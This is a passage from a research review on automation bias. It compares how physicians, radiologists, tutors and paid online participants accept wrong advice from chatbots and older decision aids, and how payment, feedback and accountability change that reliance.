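| Reasoning ability and need for cognition | No matching test | Fewer wrong answers followed relative to those corrected | Untested on one side |

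## What professionals, students and paid online participants each show

The experiments on older decision aids tested students as well as professionals, and not all the chatbot experiments recruited paid participants online. A simple split between professionals and online participants therefore can't explain any difference in the results. NASA's simulator studies used airline pilots, but undergraduates flew Skitka's simulation, engineering students supervised the space capsule in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, and medical students wrote the prescriptions in Lyell and colleagues' study. Shaw and Nave ran their first chatbot study in a university laboratory, and other researchers have run language-model experiments with physicians.

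### Physicians advised by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

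Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3 percent with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

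These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received good recommendations for three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was twice the average, or 28 points for the overall score and about 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still.

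But not all of the difference is harm. The comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so the difference also includes any benefit that the other group missed:

difference = (accuracy with right advice − unaided accuracy) + (unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice)

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, when the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 39.5 points lower than when it was right, but only 14.3 points lower than among people working alone.

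The missed benefit may have been small for the physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. If good advice adds so little to physicians' scores, harm accounts for most of the 14 points in the Pakistani trial. This is only a rough guide, because the two trials used different physicians and cases.

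The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions without advice. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after their residency. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that finds passages in medical texts and has a language model answer from them. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The language model made all of CORA's errors itself, as the researchers didn't plant any.

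Over 736 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. The advice could help or harm only where exactly one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first:

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Wrong at first, then adopted CORA's right answer | Right at first, then resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
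| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The last column shows relative self-reliance. Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they usually gave it up when they thought a passage supported the wrong answer.

Physicians were sensible to take the passages into account. In the cases in the table, CORA was right 84 percent of the time (121 of 144) when physicians saw support for its answer and 67 percent of the time (50 of 75) when they saw none. The 92 percent also reflects a general reluctance to change their answers, since physicians who saw no support rejected 33 of CORA's 50 right answers too. They would have been right more often in those cases if they had always adopted CORA's answer.

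The results do not establish that citations cause physicians to accept errors. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. No group received answers without citations, and the two percentages for resistance rest on only 48 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and they call for experiments that vary the quality of citations separately from the correctness of the advice. They also withheld the names of the guidelines and textbook, and physicians might find a citation more persuasive if it names a respected source.

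According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 cases. The physicians were right in 48 of these (52 percent) before seeing its advice and 31 (34 percent) afterwards, a loss of 18 percentage points, or 35 percent of their initial right answers. Both figures fall within the ranges for older aids. Physicians changing their minds for reasons other than CORA's advice probably explains little of this loss. When CORA agreed with a physician's right answer, the physician changed it to a wrong one in only 6 of 473 cases, although the agreement would have discouraged changes.

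### Whether experience protects people

Radiologists have shown larger effects with an aid that was not a chatbot. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

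| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

As in the Pakistani trial, these differences compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. They show how much accuracy depended on the suggestion, but not how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

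The missing baseline also makes it harder to say why the very experienced radiologists did better. They may have known the right category more often, or they may have been more willing to keep it when the system disagreed. If wrong suggestions never corrected a mistake:

accuracy with wrong advice = unaided accuracy × share of right answers kept

By this formula, knowledge alone could explain the results only if, without help, the very experienced group was 2.3 times as accurate as the inexperienced group (45.5 / 19.8). That would be a very large gap between qualified radiologists, so the very experienced ones probably also kept more of their right answers, though there were only five of them.

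Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it put an image in too high a category. Higher categories generally indicate more suspicion of cancer, so the radiologists may have thought that choosing too high a category was the safer mistake. In the written scenarios, Skitka's students showed a similar preference for acting.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a smaller mammography study with an unaided baseline, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. This 32-point loss is close to the 25 points that film readers lost in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 study when their software marked nothing. Professionals' omission errors therefore rose by a similar amount with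 AI and with much older software, though both studies used unusually difficult sets of cases.

Other evidence suggests that experience reduces the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

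Professionals can also give advice too little weight on some tasks. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of AI-assisted diagnosis. The AI influenced decisions most when clinicians were reading X-rays. With MRI scans, clinicians held so strongly to their first answers that they lost some of the benefit of the advice.

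Whether people accept wrong advice may depend little on whether it comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This supports Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' argument that people defer to a chatbot much as they would to a confident human adviser.

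### Giving tutors and online participants the same task

Physicians and laypeople worked on different problems in these studies, so differences in their results could come from the participants or the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave the same task to 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. After a short lesson, everyone judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it credited the student's effort rather than ability. They made 20 judgments without AI and more with GPT-4's verdicts, which were wrong on 4 of every 20 items. In some sets, GPT-4 also gave written reasons.

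The table shows how often people made mistakes on the items that GPT-4 got wrong:

| Participants | No AI | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| People from Prolific | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% |

A wrong verdict by itself lowered accuracy by 14 points among the tutors and 22 among the people from Prolific. Tutors thus lost 30 percent of the right answers they gave without AI, and people from Prolific lost 47 percent. If this result is typical, online participants adopt more errors than professionals do. However, the difference of about 8 points is small compared with the spread among the older aids, whose errors lowered accuracy by 13 to 57 points.

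Written reasons reduced the tutors' lead in accuracy over the people from Prolific to about 5 percentage points, which was not a significant difference. Experiments that show professionals a verdict without reasons may therefore overstate how well they would resist a chatbot's errors, since chatbots usually explain their answers.

Because they resisted the AI, the tutors also made more mistakes than the people from Prolific when GPT-4's verdict was right (on 20.6 percent of items, compared with 13.4 percent). The tutors were no better at the task without AI, when 69.6 percent of their judgments were right, compared with 71.4 percent for the other group. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. Age may also have contributed, since the tutors were 22 years old on average and the people from Prolific were 39. The experiment therefore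 shows that people with professional training followed the AI less, but it doesn't show that greater skill made them better at catching its mistakes.

### The same puzzles in a laboratory and online

Shaw and Nave used nearly the same procedure in Study 1, where people worked in private cubicles on standard computers, and Study 3, where people from Prolific used their own computers. The comparison below uses the 212 people in the Study 3 control group, who received neither bonuses nor feedback.

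| | Laboratory (Study 1) | Prolific (Study 3 control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer after opening the chatbot | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Followed a right answer after opening the chatbot | 92.7% | 87.6% |

Participants followed wrong answers at almost the same rate in the laboratory (Study 1) and online (Study 3). Each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rates are unlikely to differ by more than 5 or 6 points. The high rate in Study 1 is therefore not peculiar to its laboratory, and the high rate in Study 3 can't be attributed simply to careless online participants. Laboratory participants did distinguish somewhat better between right and wrong answers. They followed right answers 13 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points online.

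Shaw and Nave did not randomly assign people to the laboratory or Prolific, and only the online participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, so the comparison between settings was not controlled. Differences between the samples could also have offset one another.

### Problems with paid online samples

Most concerns about online participants have a predictable effect on error adoption, but the effect is not always upward.

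Take inattention. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers may fail to capture people's reliance on AI if participants make little effort. Suppose that attentive participants adopt 70 percent of planted errors and that 10 percent of the sample pays no attention:

measured rate = 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × rate among inattentive participants

If inattentive people copy every answer from the chatbot, the measured rate rises to 73 percent. If they choose at random between two options, it falls to 68 percent. If they type arbitrary numbers in reply to a puzzle, they almost never match the planted error, and the rate falls to 63 percent. The effect may be smaller in practice. In *Just Be Human* (2026), a study of ways to detect language models posing as people, only 29 of the 1,000 participants recruited through Prolific failed the attention check.

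Haste is unlikely to account for much of the 80 percent. Copying an answer is quicker than checking it, so haste should make people follow more wrong answers, and Prolific participants who receive a fixed payment earn more per hour by finishing sooner. However, only one person in *Just Be Human* finished in under 90 seconds, while the researchers excluded 43 for taking more than 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the time tutors and people from Prolific spent on each judgment. Even the 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's Study 2 did not reliably make people follow more wrong answers.

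Many researchers admit only people with experience of research studies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) required at least 50 earlier submissions on Prolific, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate chatbots, required more than 100 completed studies. This experience should make participants less likely to adopt errors, because they may have learned that researchers plant mistakes. They may also have seen puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, and someone who remembers the trick can solve a new version with different numbers. However, Shaw and Nave's online participants did no better alone than the people in the laboratory, so there is no sign that familiarity helped them.

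Participants may also secretly use their own chatbots. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older recruitment site. It flagged 8 percent of 50 Prolific participants as using language models, compared with 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Estimates for Prolific vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study without bot protection in which 45 percent of participants showed signs of possible language-model use. Comprehension tests can stop some automated programs, but *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an economic experiment, acknowledges that people who consult a chatbot on a second device are much harder to detect.

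Participants who secretly check a planted error with an accurate chatbot will usually reject it, which lowers the measured rate of error adoption. If 8 percent of participants check and reject the error on every question, a measured rate of 80 percent implies a rate of about 87 percent among everyone else (80 / 0.92).

Hidden use can also distort the unaided baseline, because people in the group without a chatbot have the most reason to use their own. Suppose that 8 percent of them do so and always get the right answer, while nobody in the other group does. With the figures from Study 1, unaided accuracy would rise from 46 to about 50 percent, and the apparent loss from a wrong chatbot would grow from 14 points to about 19. If the same share of people did this in both groups, the apparent loss would shrink to about 13 points.

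Shaw and Nave's results suggest that their online participants got limited help from other chatbots. The participants followed 80 percent of the wrong answers they saw, so another chatbot can have helped them catch at most 20 percent. They were right only 42 percent of the time on the puzzle they had to solve alone, which would be surprisingly low if many had consulted an accurate chatbot.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict when participants have an AI agent do the entire study. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* warns that such agents can already work through an experiment in a browser without human oversight. An agent might correct the planted errors or repeat them, but either way its answers would not measure how readily people accept a chatbot's mistakes.

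## What money, accountability and real consequences change

In most chatbot experiments, people lose nothing by handing in a wrong answer. They might accept so many errors only because they don't care, and might check a chatbot's advice about a medicine or a tax return. The same objection applies to older aids. The students in Skitka's flight simulation took part for course credit and followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, so low stakes alone can't explain a difference between chatbots and older aids. But if people stop accepting errors once something depends on the answer, we can't learn much from either set of results about how they behave outside the laboratory.

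### Why small stakes could lead people to defer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this objection into a formula. A person can either accept an AI system's answer or work on the problem, which takes effort. If all the costs and benefits are expressed in money, a person who knows the odds does best to accept the AI's answer when:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort / (reward + penalty)

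Suppose a person can solve a puzzle 80 percent of the time by working on it, the chatbot is right 70 percent of the time, and the person would want 3 cents for doing the work. If a right answer earns 20 cents and a wrong one costs nothing, the work is worth doing only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3/20, or 15 percentage points. The person should therefore accept the chatbot's answer whenever the chatbot is right at least 65 percent of the time, as it is here, despite being the better solver. If a right answer earns a dollar, the threshold rises to 77 percent, and the person should do the work.

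On this account, higher stakes should make people defer less, but only to the extent that they were deferring to save effort. Someone who wrongly believes the chatbot is more accurate will still accept its answer, however much is at stake.

### Payment and feedback on the puzzles

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of stakes in Study 3, with 450 people from Prolific. One group solved the puzzles as before. The other group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

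| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed a right answer after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong, over all trials | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right when the chatbot was right, over all trials | 68.5% | 81.0% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had not just become more suspicious of every answer. Even so, they followed nearly 58 percent of the wrong ones.

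The doubling overstates the improvement, because the same people also became much better at solving puzzles alone, and people who have solved a puzzle have a reason to reject a wrong answer to it. Compared with working alone, access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 18.7 points with payment and feedback and by 11.7 points without them. Those losses were 29 and 28 percent of the right answers people would otherwise have given. The 7-point difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the overall harm shrank.

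The result is somewhat better on trials where people opened the chatbot. People with payment and feedback rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle on 37 percent of these trials. If they would otherwise have matched the 64.2 percent baseline, they lost about 42 percent of their right answers. In the other group, at most 20 percent could have solved the puzzle after seeing a wrong answer, a loss of at least 53 percent.

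The extra effort also made deferring to the chatbot harder to justify than in Study 1, where an average participant who disagreed with it had a slight reason to prefer its answer. In the paid group, the person would be right and the chatbot wrong 32 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.5), and the reverse would happen 18 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.36). The chatbot would therefore be right in only 36 percent of disagreements, and feedback gave people a chance to find this out. Still, some of those who followed its wrong answers would have made the same mistakes alone.

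Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which made the difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues varied feedback by itself in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

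When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the difference was not significant. Feedback can make people much more resistant to a bad source, even without extra money, so it may explain a good part of the change in Study 3.

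However, learning that a model is always wrong is easier than dealing with one that is right half the time, like Shaw and Nave's. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had talked to a half-right model moved significantly toward its false claims in the final conversation, despite the feedback. This result comes from only 21 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Payment by itself seems to help less. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which some people earned a bonus for accuracy. On items the AI got wrong, people working without AI help were right 67.1 percent of the time with the bonus and 61.4 percent without the bonus, a barely significant difference. Among people who had the AI's help, the bonus did not significantly reduce over-reliance. It also did not raise accuracy overall. As in Study 3, people seem to have tried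 harder without becoming much less likely to follow wrong advice.

### Film questions and the freedom to decline

Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment on a task where trying harder helps much less. In five experiments, 3,132 people from Prolific answered or declined the six questions about visual details in films. The researchers counted blank replies and random typing as declining, but not hesitant guesses such as "green?".

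The first two experiments did not pay participants for accuracy. In the first, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult a live language model declined 6 percent. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using replies saved from the first experiment. This time, people declined 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

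In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The most they could gain this way, $0.60, was more than the basic fee of £0.30. The first of these experiments, with 812 people, stated the rule once and asked for a confidence rating after each question. The second, with 843, repeated the rule beside every question and dropped the ratings. The third, with 853, also displayed the AI's reply automatically, so nobody could avoid seeing it.

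| | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | | | | |
| Rule stated once | 17.3% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Rule repeated | 31.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Rule repeated, advice automatic | 34.5% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| Rule stated once | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Rule repeated | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
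| Rule repeated, advice automatic | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| **Confidence, from 0 to 100** | | | | |
| Rule stated once | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| **Requests for advice, out of 6** | | | | |
| Rule stated once | n/a | n/a | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Rule repeated | n/a | n/a | 5.27 | 4.53 |

Without payment, people who saw the AI's replies seem to have copied nearly all of them. The researchers scored at least one of the 18 stored replies as right, because it correctly gave a turtle's colour as green. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have been right about 6 percent of the time, close to the 7.2 percent for people who saw the advice automatically.

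When pay didn't depend on their answers, people with access to the AI gave 62 to 73 percent fewer right answers than they would have without it. Paying for right answers reduced that loss to between 41 and 48 percent. The improvement was significant in the two experiments that repeated the payment rule, but not in the one that stated it once. People asked for less advice when money was at stake, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because payment also doubled the share of right answers when advice appeared automatically. Some people must have read the AI's reply and overruled it.

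This differs from Study 3, where the overall loss did not shrink, and the type of task may explain why. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which payment for performance improved work only on tasks where extra effort helps. Effort helps with the puzzles, but the film questions depend on memory, and payment did not change unaided accuracy in two of the three film experiments. People who wanted the money had little to gain from thinking harder about the film questions, so they could do better mainly by relying less on the AI.

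Even with payment, people with access to AI did badly under the rule. At the rates in the table, they would have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while people without AI would have lost 3 to 7 cents and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments. When the rule was repeated, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. When advice was automatic, payment raised the rate by 5 points without AI, which was not significant, and 6 points with it.

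The researchers conclude that payment and AI acted largely independently, but this depends on measuring the change in percentage points. So few people declined with AI that a rise of 6 points was a more than fourfold increase, whereas the increase without AI was at most about 30 percent. In relative terms, payment had more effect with AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Declining was still far rarer with AI than without it.

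Asking people to rate their confidence may also have affected their willingness to decline questions more than a payment of 10 cents did. People without AI or payment declined 17 percent of the questions when they had to give these ratings, but 32 to 44 percent in the experiments without them. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing.

### Whether following the film advice was sensible

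As with the puzzles, whether deference is sensible depends on what people could know about the tool, not on how accurate it turned out to be. This undercuts Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that their design rules out sensible deference. They argue that because the advice is nearly always wrong, people who stop saying "I don't know" can't be making good use of a reliable tool.

Participants knew very little about the chatbot. The researchers did not name the model, and they do not report telling participants how accurate it was. Each person saw only one reply to a question, so nobody could notice that different stored replies described the same team's uniforms as blue, yellow or white. People had to judge the chatbot by their general experience of chatbots, which may have misled them, since this model did much worse on the questions than leading models.

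Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile when:

chance of being right × 10 cents > chance of being wrong × 10 cents

Answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. People without AI were right on only about 28 percent of the questions, so many of them had good reason to decline. Someone who expected a chatbot to know the answer more than half the time had good reason to use its reply. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the threshold. Answering was reasonable given their beliefs, but they were too confident.

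The design therefore shows that the advice did harm, but it doesn't show that people were foolish to take it. People gave fewer right answers with the AI than without it, so the AI must have displaced some right answers they would have given alone, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge.

The effect of payment suggests that some participants doubted the tool, since anyone certain it was right would have consulted and followed it just as often with money at stake. They may not have bothered to act on their doubts until a mistake could cost them money.

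Researchers could better test whether deference is sensible by varying how often the tool is right and telling people the rate. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the AI were usually correct.

### What the payment rewards

Payment doesn't always make people rely on advice less. Students in Yaniv's experiment earned a bonus for accurate estimates and still discounted advice, so a lack of stakes can't explain the discounting.

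Holstein and colleagues tested whether paying people specifically for independent work would reduce their reliance on AI. They asked 180 people from Prolific to identify the objects in 30 distorted images within five minutes. An image classifier, not a chatbot, suggested a label for each image and showed its confidence. People either accepted the label or chose one from 16 options.

One group earned £0.06 for each right answer, however they reached it. Another earned £0.03 for a right answer and a further £0.03 if they had chosen the label themselves. A third group earned £0.03 for a right answer and a further £0.06 if they had chosen the label themselves, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

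| Payment | Accepted the AI's label without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for independent work on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced measured reliance on the AI, but accuracy changed by only about a point. Some people got around the rule by choosing to solve an image themselves, then entering the label the AI had just shown them and collecting the bonus. Holstein and colleagues put the rate at 45.4 percent when every image carried a bonus, compared with 17.3 percent without one. Some of these matching answers may have been honest agreement, but several participants said they had copied the AI for the money.

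The targeted bonus helped more on images that people usually classify better than the AI, where it raised accuracy from 50 to 57 percent. The bonus on every image slightly lowered accuracy on those same images. Paying staff to disagree with a chatbot, or to appear to work without it, could likewise change what they report without making their decisions more accurate.

### Having to answer for a decision

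People may also check more thoroughly if they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with 181 people, using the same kind of flight simulation as Skitka's report. Holding people accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy reduced their errors with the automated aid, but holding them accountable for speed did not.

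This fits the results on payment, where the effect also depends on what people have to answer for. A manager who judges staff by how quickly they finish holds them accountable in a way that doesn't reward checking.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable pilots were in their 1998 simulator study, in which pilots missed over half of the problems that the automation failed to report. Making pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

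The pilots' sense of accountability may have made them careful, but Mosier and colleagues found the relationship only in a later analysis, and pilots may have described themselves as accountable because they had checked the instruments. Some of their recollections were also unreliable, because they tended to remember seeing expected readings that were never there. The imposed accountability made no difference, perhaps because pilots already feel answerable for a flight.

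Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them check an AI system's advice more carefully. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose among job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some received only general information. The warning about errors led people to check the applicants' data more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not, although the researchers had expected it to. People who checked more also tended to choose better-suited applicants. A reminder is much weaker than having to explain a bad choice to an employer, so the result does not rule out an effect of real accountability.

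These experiments all used older or non-conversational aids. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, both offered participants money but did not ask them to justify their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues note that the effect of putting people's reputations at stake is unknown. Holding people accountable for accuracy might make them accept fewer of a chatbot's errors, as it did in the flight simulation. But chatbot users often have nothing like the simulation's gauges to check, and they might justify their answers with the chatbot's reasons.

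### Harm to other people

None of these experiments shows what people do when accepting an error would hurt someone else. The pilots flew simulators, the patients in the prescribing experiments were fictional, and the donation study had no errors to accept. Marcoccia and colleagues call errors with real-world consequences a priority for further research.

Holstein and colleagues' formula suggests that people will defer less when the stakes are high, because the effort of checking is small compared with a large reward or penalty. But this assumes that the person making the decision bears the consequences. A missed diagnosis can be disastrous for a patient while making little difference to a doctor's pay, and a long list of other patients leaves the doctor less time for each check. Holstein and colleagues name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as areas where heavy workloads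 and weak incentives could lead people to defer too much.

High stakes also help only if people can find out that the advice is wrong. In the film experiments, where most people did not know the answers, even those with money to lose were far too confident in what the AI told them.
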